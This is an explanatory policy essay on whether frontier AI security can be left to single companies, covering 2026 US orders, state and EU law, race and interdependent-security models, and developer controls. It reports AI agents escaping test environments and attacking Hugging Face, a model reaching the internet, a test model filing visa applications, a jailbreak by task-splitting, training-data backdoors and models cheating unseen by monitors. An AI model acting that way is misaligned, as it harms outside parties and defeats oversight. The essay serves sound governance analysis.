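# Can one company govern AI security, or does it take shared institutions?

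## AI security problems and who handles them now

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These companies largely decide for themselves how to guard and test the models and what to stop customers from doing with them. That may be enough, or the job may take shared institutions, meaning standing bodies that have duties towards several companies or countries and that no single one of them controls. The question predates 2026, but two developments that year made it hard to put off.

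One problem was a jump in AI models' hacking ability. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) explains that President Trump's June order on AI followed reports that frontier models could find and exploit software flaws at scale. Anthropic had already restricted one such model to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The other problem was a run of incidents in which AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, attacked systems that nobody had told them to attack. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, OpenAI and other companies often disclosed these incidents weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

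### Theft, attacks and models out of bounds

A trained model is stored as files of numbers called weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own machines and strip out its safeguards, so model theft is an AI security problem in its own right. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of a language model called LLaMA to approved researchers. About a week later, somebody posted them on a public message board, and Meta could not get them back. LLaMA was a modest system, and the leak did little visible damage. If the weights of one of today's best models leaked, its developer would also be unable to recover them.

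Attackers can also misuse a model without stealing it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. The attackers had ordinary access to the model and got round its refusals by posing as security testers and splitting the work into tasks that looked harmless. The larger fear is an attack on essential services. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes US officials' worry that hackers could use frontier models to attack the software behind banks, hospitals and energy networks. Biological weapons raise the same difficulty, because much of the relevant knowledge is dual-use, or useful for medicine as well as for weapons.

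A model can also cause harm by acting outside its permitted bounds, even when no one has stolen it or deliberately misused it. The clearest case came in the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke out of its testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face had no part in the test and no say in how OpenAI ran it.

### Who tests the models

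The main defence against the last two problems is pre-release testing, which checks a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before the public can use it. Testers might ask the model to break into a practice network or help plan a biological attack, or they might give it a chance to escape its restrictions and watch what it does. The company then compares the results with its safety framework, its published rules on which safeguards each dangerous ability requires. For instance, a model that passes a certain level of hacking skill might need closer monitoring of its users or stronger protection of its weights. The company usually picks the tests, sets the levels and decides whether the model has reached them.

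Outsiders do some of this work too. Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research examine models by agreement with the developer, who controls how much they see and for how long. Several governments, including Japan's and Singapore's, have also founded AI safety institutes. Britain set up what is now the UK AI Security Institute in 2023, and its staff test frontier models, often before release, with the developers' cooperation. The American counterpart, in the Commerce Department, was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Neither the British nor the American body was founded with the power to demand access to a model or block its release.

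The American center is also struggling. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A director who started in April 2026 lost the job within days, the next resigned after a few months, and by November the head of the parent institute was filling in. The center has stopped publishing its safety reports on particular models, and in August members of Congress began asking why. OpenAI, whose models the center examines, has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

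The center's independence is also in doubt. ABC News found that its officials now report informally to a White House office, and critics fear that political staff could soften findings to suit the industry. Others argue that closeness to the president might bring the center prominence and funds. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department prompted a plan to move three senior people, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Either way, the public cannot check whether anyone has pressured a tester that publishes nothing.

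Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Its members exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats. The forum publishes guidance on testing, but it does not inspect or punish its members.

### What the law requires

The main federal text is the executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The White House had postponed a ceremony planned for 21 May over concerns about American competitiveness, and the final version was less strict, with the government's proposed review window cut from 90 days to 30, as the law firm Taft recounts in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

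Taft describes the scheme as a voluntary security review before public release. The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is worded a little differently. Developers may let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before it goes to "other trusted partners", which may be well before the public launch. The order sets no minimum, so a developer could offer only three days. The developer and the government select the partners together, and the partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

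The scope is also narrow. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified process for measuring advanced cyber capabilities. A model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. Agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary framework. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, puts the deadline at 1 August in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*.

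Section 3(c) explicitly states that nothing in that part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Congress could still pass a licensing law, but no agency can claim the power to require licences from this text. A developer who ignores the review scheme faces no penalty under it.

The order also gave the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency 30 days to form a shared clearinghouse, again voluntary, with AI companies and infrastructure operators. Its purpose is to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. In mid-July the White House said it would bring the companies and operators together to do this, Insurance Journal reported. The order separately directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

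Binding duties on the developers come from two American states and the European Union.

| Law | Companies covered | Main duties | Deadline for reporting an incident | Top penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations; the heaviest duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; send the state summaries of risks from models in internal use; protect whistleblowers | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
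| New York's RAISE Act, as amended, in force from January 2027 | Large frontier developers, with a similar revenue test | Publish a safety framework and follow it; answer to a new office in the state's financial regulator | 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 operations | Test models, including by simulated attack; assess and reduce serious risks; secure the weights; send the EU's AI Office a report on each model | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

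The two state laws make a company's promises binding but let the company write them, so a developer can comply by meeting an undemanding framework of its own. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights is reportable only if it causes death or injury, so the state's emergency office might never learn of a quiet theft by a foreign intelligence service. The European code calls for a report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, and it counts the copying of weights as one, even when the model copies itself.

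Signing the code is optional, and Meta declined to in 2025. Signing is one way to show compliance with the AI Act, but the Act's duties bind companies whether they sign or not. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines and, as a last resort, by restricting a model or withdrawing it from the European market. Even in the EU, a company does not need approval before it launches a model.

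### The accord and the Clayton task force

At the end of September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI agreed to a White House accord. The companies committed to stronger internal security controls, independent safety evaluations and board oversight of frontier development, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*. Trump has called the accord "morally binding". ABC News reported in November that his administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

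Days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and Trump said it would consult consumers, religious organisations and infrastructure providers as well as AI companies (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). It has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026), so it must persuade companies to cooperate or work through agencies that already have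 power over them.

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists these as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". This remit is wider than the June order's because it includes biology and runaway models. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord, and Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and other failures.

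The meeting did not cover new laws or rules, but the leaders had warned companies that week that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the first case before them involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The four officials had no legal powers, and how they would enforce the warning was left open.

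When members met again on 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents. The group also discussed how banks, energy firms and emergency services could disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. The timing was awkward because, as Constantin notes, the 2015 law that shields American businesses when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire in December.

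### Four possible answers

Suppose a company's own tests show, a week before launch, that its new agent can break out of a sealed test environment. Who decides what happens next?

If each company governs AI security alone, its managers do so under a framework they wrote. They may consult outside evaluators and may have to report serious incidents to the state, but they decide whether to launch a system. The United States is close to this arrangement today.

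Under an industry-funded body, the company would have to meet a standard its competitors helped write, and could be fined or expelled if it launched without meeting it. Such a body is usually called a self-regulatory organisation, and a government agency normally oversees it, as the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the organisation that disciplines American stockbrokers. In the Council on Foreign Relations article, the former NSA official Vinh Nguyen predicts that Clayton will quietly encourage the six companies in the accord to form such a body.

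A public authority with power over releases would make the decision instead of the industry. The company would submit its evidence, and officials answerable to a legislature could forbid the launch until the fault was fixed.

Regulators have authority only within their own jurisdictions. If a company launched an AI agent from a country whose government did not scrutinize it, an American or European regulator could keep the agent out of its own market but could not stop the launch. An international institution would try to close that gap with common standards and inspections, but could do so only as far as its member governments allowed.

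## Why one company's precautions may not be enough

Proposals for an industry body, a national authority or an international one all start from the claim that a company could look after its own models well and still leave the public exposed. Five premises support this claim, some stronger than others.

### The five premises

Much of the harm from an AI security failure falls on outsiders, a cost that economists call an externality. Hugging Face, for example, had to deal with the results of OpenAI's test. A company that counts only its own losses will spend too little on prevention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research survey by an international group of experts, adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A hospital that loses its records to a hacker may never learn which model wrote the attack code.

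Rivals also develop the same abilities. If one company withholds a model that can break into power stations, it delays the threat only until a competitor builds another. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues more generally that strong security at one company does little good if attackers can exploit a competitor's weaker system. A lead of several years would give everyone else time to prepare, but a few months might not be enough.

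A dangerous model can be released even if every company is careful and none is greedy or dishonest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) refers to the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everyone. Suppose five such companies have each built an equally dangerous model, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging its own to be safe. If they make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one of them releases its model is 41%.

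A developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. The company that judges the risk also profits from the release, so a finding of danger costs it revenue. Because test results are often ambiguous, this incentive can sway a decision without anyone lying about the data.

No AI company controls the software, laboratories and networks that an attacker would use or damage. A developer can train its model to refuse questions about pathogens, but it cannot make a laboratory check its customers or a hospital install a patch. *Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, concludes that "no single country, company, or institution" can deal with the security challenges alone. The post gives its authors' views, not an official OECD position. One of its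 examples is that attackers can adapt some of the hidden instructions that hijack one model to work on others. Another is researchers' finding that as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, in models of very different sizes. Someone who placed such documents on the public web could reach several developers' models at once. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it also said that no one organisation could solve these problems.

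### Minimum, maximum or sum

One company's safety therefore depends on what others do, but the way their separate efforts combine differs from problem to problem. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) distinguishes three cases. In a weakest-link problem, everyone's safety equals the smallest effort anyone makes. In a best-shot problem, it equals the largest. In the third case, which economists had usually assumed, it depends on the sum of everyone's efforts.

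Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the same scheme to computer security and illustrates it with a city under siege. If attackers can climb the wall at its lowest point, the city's survival depends on the builder who works least. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, one good builder is enough. If the strength of a single wall depends on all the work put into it, everyone's work counts equally.

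Releasing a dangerous ability is a weakest-link problem, because an attacker who wants help with a pathogen can try every model that has the knowledge and use the one with the poorest safeguards. Theft works the same way, since a thief needs only one set of weights. Finding and fixing a software flaw is closer to a best-shot problem. Once one company finds the flaw and the software's maintainer publishes a patch, nobody needs to find it again, though every user still has to install the patch. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes, 2007) treats Hirshleifer's weakest-link and best-shot cases as the ends of a range, with "weaker-link" and "better-shot" problems in between. Tracking attackers is more like a sum, because each company sees some of what a hacking group does and each report adds to the picture.

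The weakest-link case worries people because one company's precautions do little to raise the chance that every company avoids a breach. Suppose five companies each have a 0.95 chance of getting through a given period without a serious breach. If their risks are independent, the chance that all five do so is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. Making one company perfectly secure raises that only to 0.81. Raising all five to 0.99 would bring it to 0.95, while one careless company at 0.70 would lower it to 0.57 if the other four stayed at 0.95. The risks may not be independent, though, because one stolen password at a shared supplier might open several companies at once. In that case, the chance that all five avoid a breach is higher than 0.77, but breaches are more likely to hit several companies together.

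Hirshleifer, however, found that people underprovide a shared good less in weakest-link problems than in the ordinary case, and more in best-shot problems. In a weakest-link problem, anyone who slackens lowers the result for everyone, himself included, so nobody can rely on others to make up the difference. In a best-shot problem, each party is tempted to wait for someone else to do the work. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports experiments in which people contributed in turn, and the results strongly confirmed the prediction.

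On that reading, the release of dangerous abilities should be the easier problem, but there are reasons to doubt this for frontier AI. Varian shows that voluntary effort can reach the socially best level when all parties are alike. When their costs and benefits differ, the party with the lowest benefit relative to its cost sets the level, and adding more parties tends to lower it. The others match that level because they have no reason to exceed it. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) points to a real provision of this kind, in which Anthropic has said that it could lower a required safeguard if another developer passed the same capability threshold without it.

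The other reason is that most of the harm is an externality. Hirshleifer's contributors live behind the wall they are building, so they suffer if it fails. An AI company whose model helps someone attack a water supply may face some embarrassment and a lawsuit, but most of the damage falls on other people. The company can therefore be content with a minimum level of precaution that those people would think far too low.

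### When a neighbour's weakness spoils the investment

Even a company that cares only about its own losses may have too little reason to protect itself. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) uses the example of airlines deciding whether to screen baggage. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in a bag checked in at Malta. Staff moved the bag between planes at Frankfurt and London, and nobody inspected it at either airport. An airline could screen every bag its own passengers checked in and still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline.

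For AI, suppose two companies share some suppliers and exchange data. Each can pay *c* for protection that rules out a direct breach. Without it, a direct breach has probability *p* and costs the company *L*. If one company is unprotected, a breach can also spread from it to the other with probability *q*, even if the other has bought protection. A company that is breached twice still loses only *L*.

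Let *L* be 100, *p* 0.2 and *q* 0.3. If the neighbour is protected, buying protection saves a company *pL*, or 20, so it will pay anything less than that. If the neighbour is unprotected, the purchase is worth less. In 30% of cases a breach arrives from next door anyway and the money is wasted. Protection is then worth *pL*(1 − *q*), or 14. These are the expected costs when protection costs 16 and when it costs 25:

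| What the companies do | Expected cost if *c* = 16 | Expected cost if *c* = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Both protect | 16 each | 25 each |
| Only one protects | 46 for the protected company, 20 for the other | 55 for the protected company, 20 for the other |
| Neither protects | 44 each | 44 each |

When protection costs 16, there are two stable outcomes. If both companies protect, neither gains by stopping, because its total cost would rise from 16 to 20. If neither protects, neither gains by starting, because its total cost would rise from 44 to 46. Both companies would much prefer the first outcome, but a company that doubts the other will protect will stay unprotected. A believable promise to protect would be enough to move them to the first outcome.

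When protection costs 25, a promise to protect is useless. A company whose neighbour protects itself expects to lose 20 if it does nothing and 25 if it also protects itself, so it does nothing. The neighbour reasons the same way, and their expected losses total 88, when protecting both companies would have cost 50. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves all of them worse off than if they had cooperated.

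The number of neighbours also matters, and Kunreuther and Heal show that its effect depends on what spreads. A bomb explodes only once, so the more airlines there are, the less likely a given dangerous bag is to end up on a given plane. A computer virus copies itself and can reach every machine on the network. If *q* is 0.1 and the other numbers stay the same, a computer owner with one unprotected neighbour will pay up to 18 for protection. The owner will pay only up to about 7.7 with nine such neighbours, and roughly 0.1 with 49. An airline with nine unprotected neighbours would still pay about 18. Stolen weights are like the virus, because using a copy does not use it up.

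The model assumes that all the companies are identical, that they decide once, and that the probabilities stay fixed whatever they do. Real attackers look for the weakest target, so one company's better security may send them to another company. The numbers are also invented. Without good data on breaches at AI companies and how they spread, nobody can tell whether the industry resembles the case at 16 or the one at 25, and the two need different remedies.

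### The cost of going slower

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

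A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If the winner's AI works, a losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's. A team that slightly reduces its safety improves its chance of winning in proportion to 1/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* times *e*. But it also adds danger in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one case in *n* when there are *n* teams. The benefit and the added danger balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If *μ*/(*en*) is greater than 1, the teams take full precautions.

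When the importance of capability (*μ*) and the enmity between teams (*e*) are both 1, two teams run a 50% risk of disaster and five teams run an 80% risk. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions, but five still run a 60% risk. A larger *μ* also reduces what a team gains by cutting corners. More competitors usually make things worse in this model, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because a weak team that takes risks is then less likely to win a crowded race.

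AI companies release new models every few months, so a race to a single finish line describes their competition only crudely. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) instead models a contest in which arriving early improves a company's odds of commercial leadership but does not guarantee it. In the model, three companies divide their computing power between research on more capable models, safety research and serving customers. Gan follows them from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, this takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, it would take 69 months, and the chance would fall to 6%.

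In the most relevant result, only one company adopts the slow pace of the common rule. Its two rivals then cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe drops to 57%. One company's restraint therefore achieves about 27% of what the same restraint would achieve if it bound all three.

Gan also separates a racing company's motives for not delaying, using cumulative hazard, which is the danger added up over the whole period. The company accepts another month's delay only if it reduces cumulative hazard by at least 0.083, whereas under the common rule a reduction of 0.0025 is enough. Of the 0.083, the wish to have profits sooner accounts for 0.0025, the fact that rivals bear two-thirds of the danger for another 0.005, and the chance to win the prize for the remaining 0.075.

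These figures depend too much on Gan's assumptions to be relied on. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability research. The prize's large role follows mostly from that second choice. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, and the danger that companies impose on each other explains more of the gap, on average, than the prize does. The direction of the result is the same in both versions.

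The model is also relevant to the White House accord, which covers safety measures but doesn't limit speed. When Gan raised every company's safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power in the model, the chance of catastrophe fell from 75% to 54%, but the companies used part of the added safety to race faster. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the chance was 4%.

### Preparing for the day prevention fails

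Mengesha makes a similar argument about what happens after prevention fails. Companies' safety frameworks cover testing models and holding back releases in much more detail than how companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments would act together if something went wrong. Mengesha's examples include a model that copies itself out of a company's systems but fails to improve itself any further, and a cyberattack that disables a biological laboratory's safety systems. Current frameworks have no explicit triggers or procedures for either.

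Mengesha thinks the gap will persist because a company bears the cost of keeping staff and equipment on standby, or of promising to withdraw a product in an emergency, while the benefit goes to everyone, including competitors that promised nothing. Companies also benefit from being vague, since a published commitment weakens their bargaining position with regulators and rivals. Cooperation is also hard when nobody knows at what point disaster would occur. Mengesha cites experiments with climate-change games in which players had to contribute jointly to avoid crossing a catastrophic threshold. Cooperation collapsed when the players did not know where the threshold was, even among those who wanted it to succeed.

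Mengesha proposes a register of responses as a remedy. A public authority would maintain a set of scenarios, and each company, operator and agency would file a plan in advance stating what would trigger action, what it would do and what resources it would use. The authority would check the plans for gaps and contradictions. Filers might put up a bond and lose it if they failed to act. Mengesha concedes that companies could file impressive plans they did not intend to carry out, that the scenarios could be the wrong ones, and that industry or officials could manipulate the process to serve their own interests.

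Nobody has tried the register, so the case for it rests on analogy with nuclear safety and disease control. The underlying complaint has become a little less true in the United States since the June order on AI. The planned clearinghouse for software flaws and the early-warning system that Emil Michael is building would help people find out about a failure, but neither commits anyone to a particular response.

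### What could change the result

Each of these models assumes that companies gain by taking risks. Several things could change that, and liability is the most direct. Kunreuther and Heal calculate that if each company had to pay for breaches that spread from it to the other, it would protect itself whenever the cost was below (*p* + *q*)*L*. In the example above, that threshold is 50 and protection costs 25, so both companies would buy it without a regulator requiring them to.

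Liability is hard to prove in practice. Investigators needed months of forensic work to establish which bag had held the bomb that destroyed Pan Am 103, and tracing a cyberattack to a particular model could be at least as hard. Varian describes a subtler problem in weakest-link cases, where the system fails unless both parties make an effort. If one party must always compensate the other in full, the other has no reason to prevent a failure and stops trying, so the system fails. His solution is a negligence rule, under which a party pays only if it fell below a set standard of care. Someone has to set that standard, and in his account a court does. Liability also becomes less effective when the damage exceeds everything the company owns.

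Reputation can help too. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several others build competing products on it. Competition generally leads the product makers to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, so it does not always erode safety. But the provider of the underlying model may invest too little, because it does not collect the full value of the safety it creates. Frontier developers are often in the provider's position. Reputation also works through customers, and the victims of a cyberattack may not be customers of any company involved.

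A large lead removes the pressure to hurry. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, when every team knows how capable the others are, the most capable team wins, and it takes more precautions the further ahead it is, reaching full precautions once its lead is at least *e*, the level of enmity between teams. But this protects the public only while the lead lasts, and the leader still cannot patch other people's software.

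The most serious challenge comes from Fudenberg and Koh (2026). *Cooperating against Catastrophe* asks whether two profit-seeking firms could restrain each other without government. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The firms can watch each other and adjust their speed at any time, so each can slow down on the understanding that it will race if the other does.

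The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to get ahead of safety. If the danger is low, restraint cannot last. If it is high, it is no longer stable for both firms to race at full speed regardless of what the other does, because each would gain by slowing down. In between, either racing or restraint can persist, much as either protection or neglect could at a cost of 16. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits, so firms that also cared about the public would find restraint easier. Self-interest may therefore restrain firms more than the simpler race models suggest, although it restrains them least when a disaster would hurt outsiders and leave the firms' profits largely intact.

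Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that develops a model internally can build up a lead before its rival sees the model and reacts. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint survives only if that delay is short. Armstrong and colleagues found nearly the opposite, that teams took greater risks when they knew more about each other's capabilities. The results differ because their teams choose once and cannot respond to what they learn, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish a rival for speeding up. AI companies release models repeatedly and watch each other closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems the better guide. It gives a reason for a trusted outsider to check what companies have built internally, even if that outsider has no power to stop them.

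That would be a modest institution, and the general argument does not require a more ambitious one. Kunreuther and Heal list several ways to get the airlines in their example to screen bags. One insurer could cover all of them and insist on screening. A government could require it and send inspectors, or fine airlines that refuse. The airlines' association could make screening a condition of membership and let members refuse bags from non-members. The OECD.AI post recommends common tests, channels for reporting vulnerabilities, shared design standards and regular talks between governments and companies, but no new regulator. Mengesha thinks a binding global arrangement is unrealistic for now and would start with national or bilateral ones with compatible procedures.

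The models help show how strong an arrangement has to be. When protection costs 16, the two companies need only a reason to trust each other, which a forum for exchanging evidence might provide. When it costs 25, they need a penalty, and a fine of just over 11 for going unprotected would be enough. When it costs 50, protecting both companies would cost 100, more than the 88 they expect to lose, so even an industry body that served its members perfectly would leave them unprotected. If outsiders stand to lose another 88, society as a whole would be better off paying the 100, but the companies will not agree to do so unless someone outside the industry can make them take those losses into account.

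## The case for leaving security to the companies

The White House accord of September 2026 left each of the six companies that signed it in charge of its own models. President Trump defended this by telling reporters that outsiders would find it very hard to get into models this complex, and he praised the "tremendous self-policing" he had seen so far, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Someone who shares this view can accept that AI failures hurt people outside the companies and still think that an outside body would handle security worse than the companies would.

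### Why companies might do it better

A developer holds the model, its training records and the logs of what it does. It also works with models that outside reviewers who check products before launch would never see. The agent that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 was mainly a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The voluntary review in Trump's June order would not have covered it, because that review takes place before a model goes to outside partners. Research can also involve larger set-ups than public use does. OpenAI gives the example of 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

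The companies employ many of the people who know how to test such models. An agency would have to hire them away or train its own, and the American testing center has too little money to do much of either. Its small budget is partly a political choice, though, since Britain gives its institute far more.

Companies can also act faster than regulators. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research model in training gained limited access to the internet and sent a question to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. The company stopped the job after two and a half hours. A regulator that relied on incident reports would have learned of it too late to help, because the state laws give companies days to file most reports.

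Developers have money at stake as well. A legal advocacy group and a law firm have brought a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, arguing that it violated a California computer-fraud law and that the agent's autonomy is no defence. Anthropic's share prospectus warns investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A business that gives AI agents access to its systems also has good reason to avoid a developer whose agents break into other people's systems.

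A weakness in this argument is that liability is "unpredictable". Anthropic told investors it was unclear which laws might apply to harm from chatbots, and a vague threat of liability gives managers little idea how much to spend on prevention. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only strong liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks.

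A law passed too early could also lock in the wrong tests. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the principles in a House AI task force report that was less than two years old. OpenAI issued a new version of its safety framework in April 2025 and was rewriting the whole framework by August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A company can rewrite its rules in weeks. Congress might take years to change a law, and in the meantime developers would spend their effort on passing outdated tests.

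This argument is strongest against a statute that prescribes particular tests. Congress could instead set the aim and let an agency update the tests. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief of global affairs, proposes something similar in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, which calls for mandatory national rules that depend on what a model can do and can change over time. A company that can tighten its own rules in weeks can also loosen them that quickly. When OpenAI published its April 2025 framework, it said it might lower its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

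### How a company's controls work

OpenAI's controls start from its *Preparedness Framework*. A model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous ability cannot go to customers until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, safeguards must also be in place during development, whether or not the company plans a release. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do. The company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

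Astra, a model that OpenAI was preparing in the summer of 2026, went through this process. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. After more tests, the company concluded that it had. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model to which OpenAI had given this rating, which required stronger safeguards but did not rule out a release.

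OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes what happens between training and launch. It divides a model's life into three stages, and staff must review both the model and its safeguards before the model moves from one stage to the next.

| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Sealed environments without an internet connection | Isolation and monitoring |
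| Internal deployment | The internet, staff messages, OpenAI's source code and its internal infrastructure | Alignment (the model's tendency to behave as its developers intend), automatic filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | The tools and data of customers around the world | Alignment, automatic filters and investigation after the event |

OpenAI uses several kinds of protection at every stage, so that if one fails, another can limit the damage or raise the alarm. The company admits that it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it puts isolation first at that stage. It tests the isolation by having teams of its own strongest models try to break out.

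日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI regards starting to use a model internally as a major change in risk, because the model's actions then directly affect the systems on which the company builds and runs its products. Before then, staff test whether the model evades security restrictions and replay records of past programming work to see how it behaves. They also check how easily they can monitor it, since a model that writes down its intention to cheat while reasoning is easier to catch than one that cheats without leaving a trace.

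Once customers are using the model, OpenAI's staff and AI agents look for people who use it to hack, work on biological weapons or copy its abilities. They can compare activity across several accounts, which helps them detect attackers who split a job into harmless-looking pieces.

A developer can also restrict who gets a dangerous ability. OpenAI offers stronger models to vetted security specialists through a programme called Daybreak and to vetted life scientists through Rosalind. Anthropic similarly restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview under Project Glasswing. This gives defenders a head start, provided the vetting works and no rival sells the same ability to everyone.

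### Safety cases

A more demanding method is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. To continue a training run, for example, a company might have to show that the model cannot reach the internet, that staff would notice if it did, and that they could stop it before it did serious damage. Each claim would need its own tests, and if the evidence for any of them was poor, the company would have to pause the run.

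A safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead, because they have to explain why the search for problems was good enough. In an ordinary test, a model passes if nobody finds a problem, even if nobody looked very hard.

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI wrote that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through repeated trial and scoring. But its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The company doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. OpenAI also judges its own safety work for now, without a regulator it has to convince, as a nuclear operator does.

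### Stopping a run or a release

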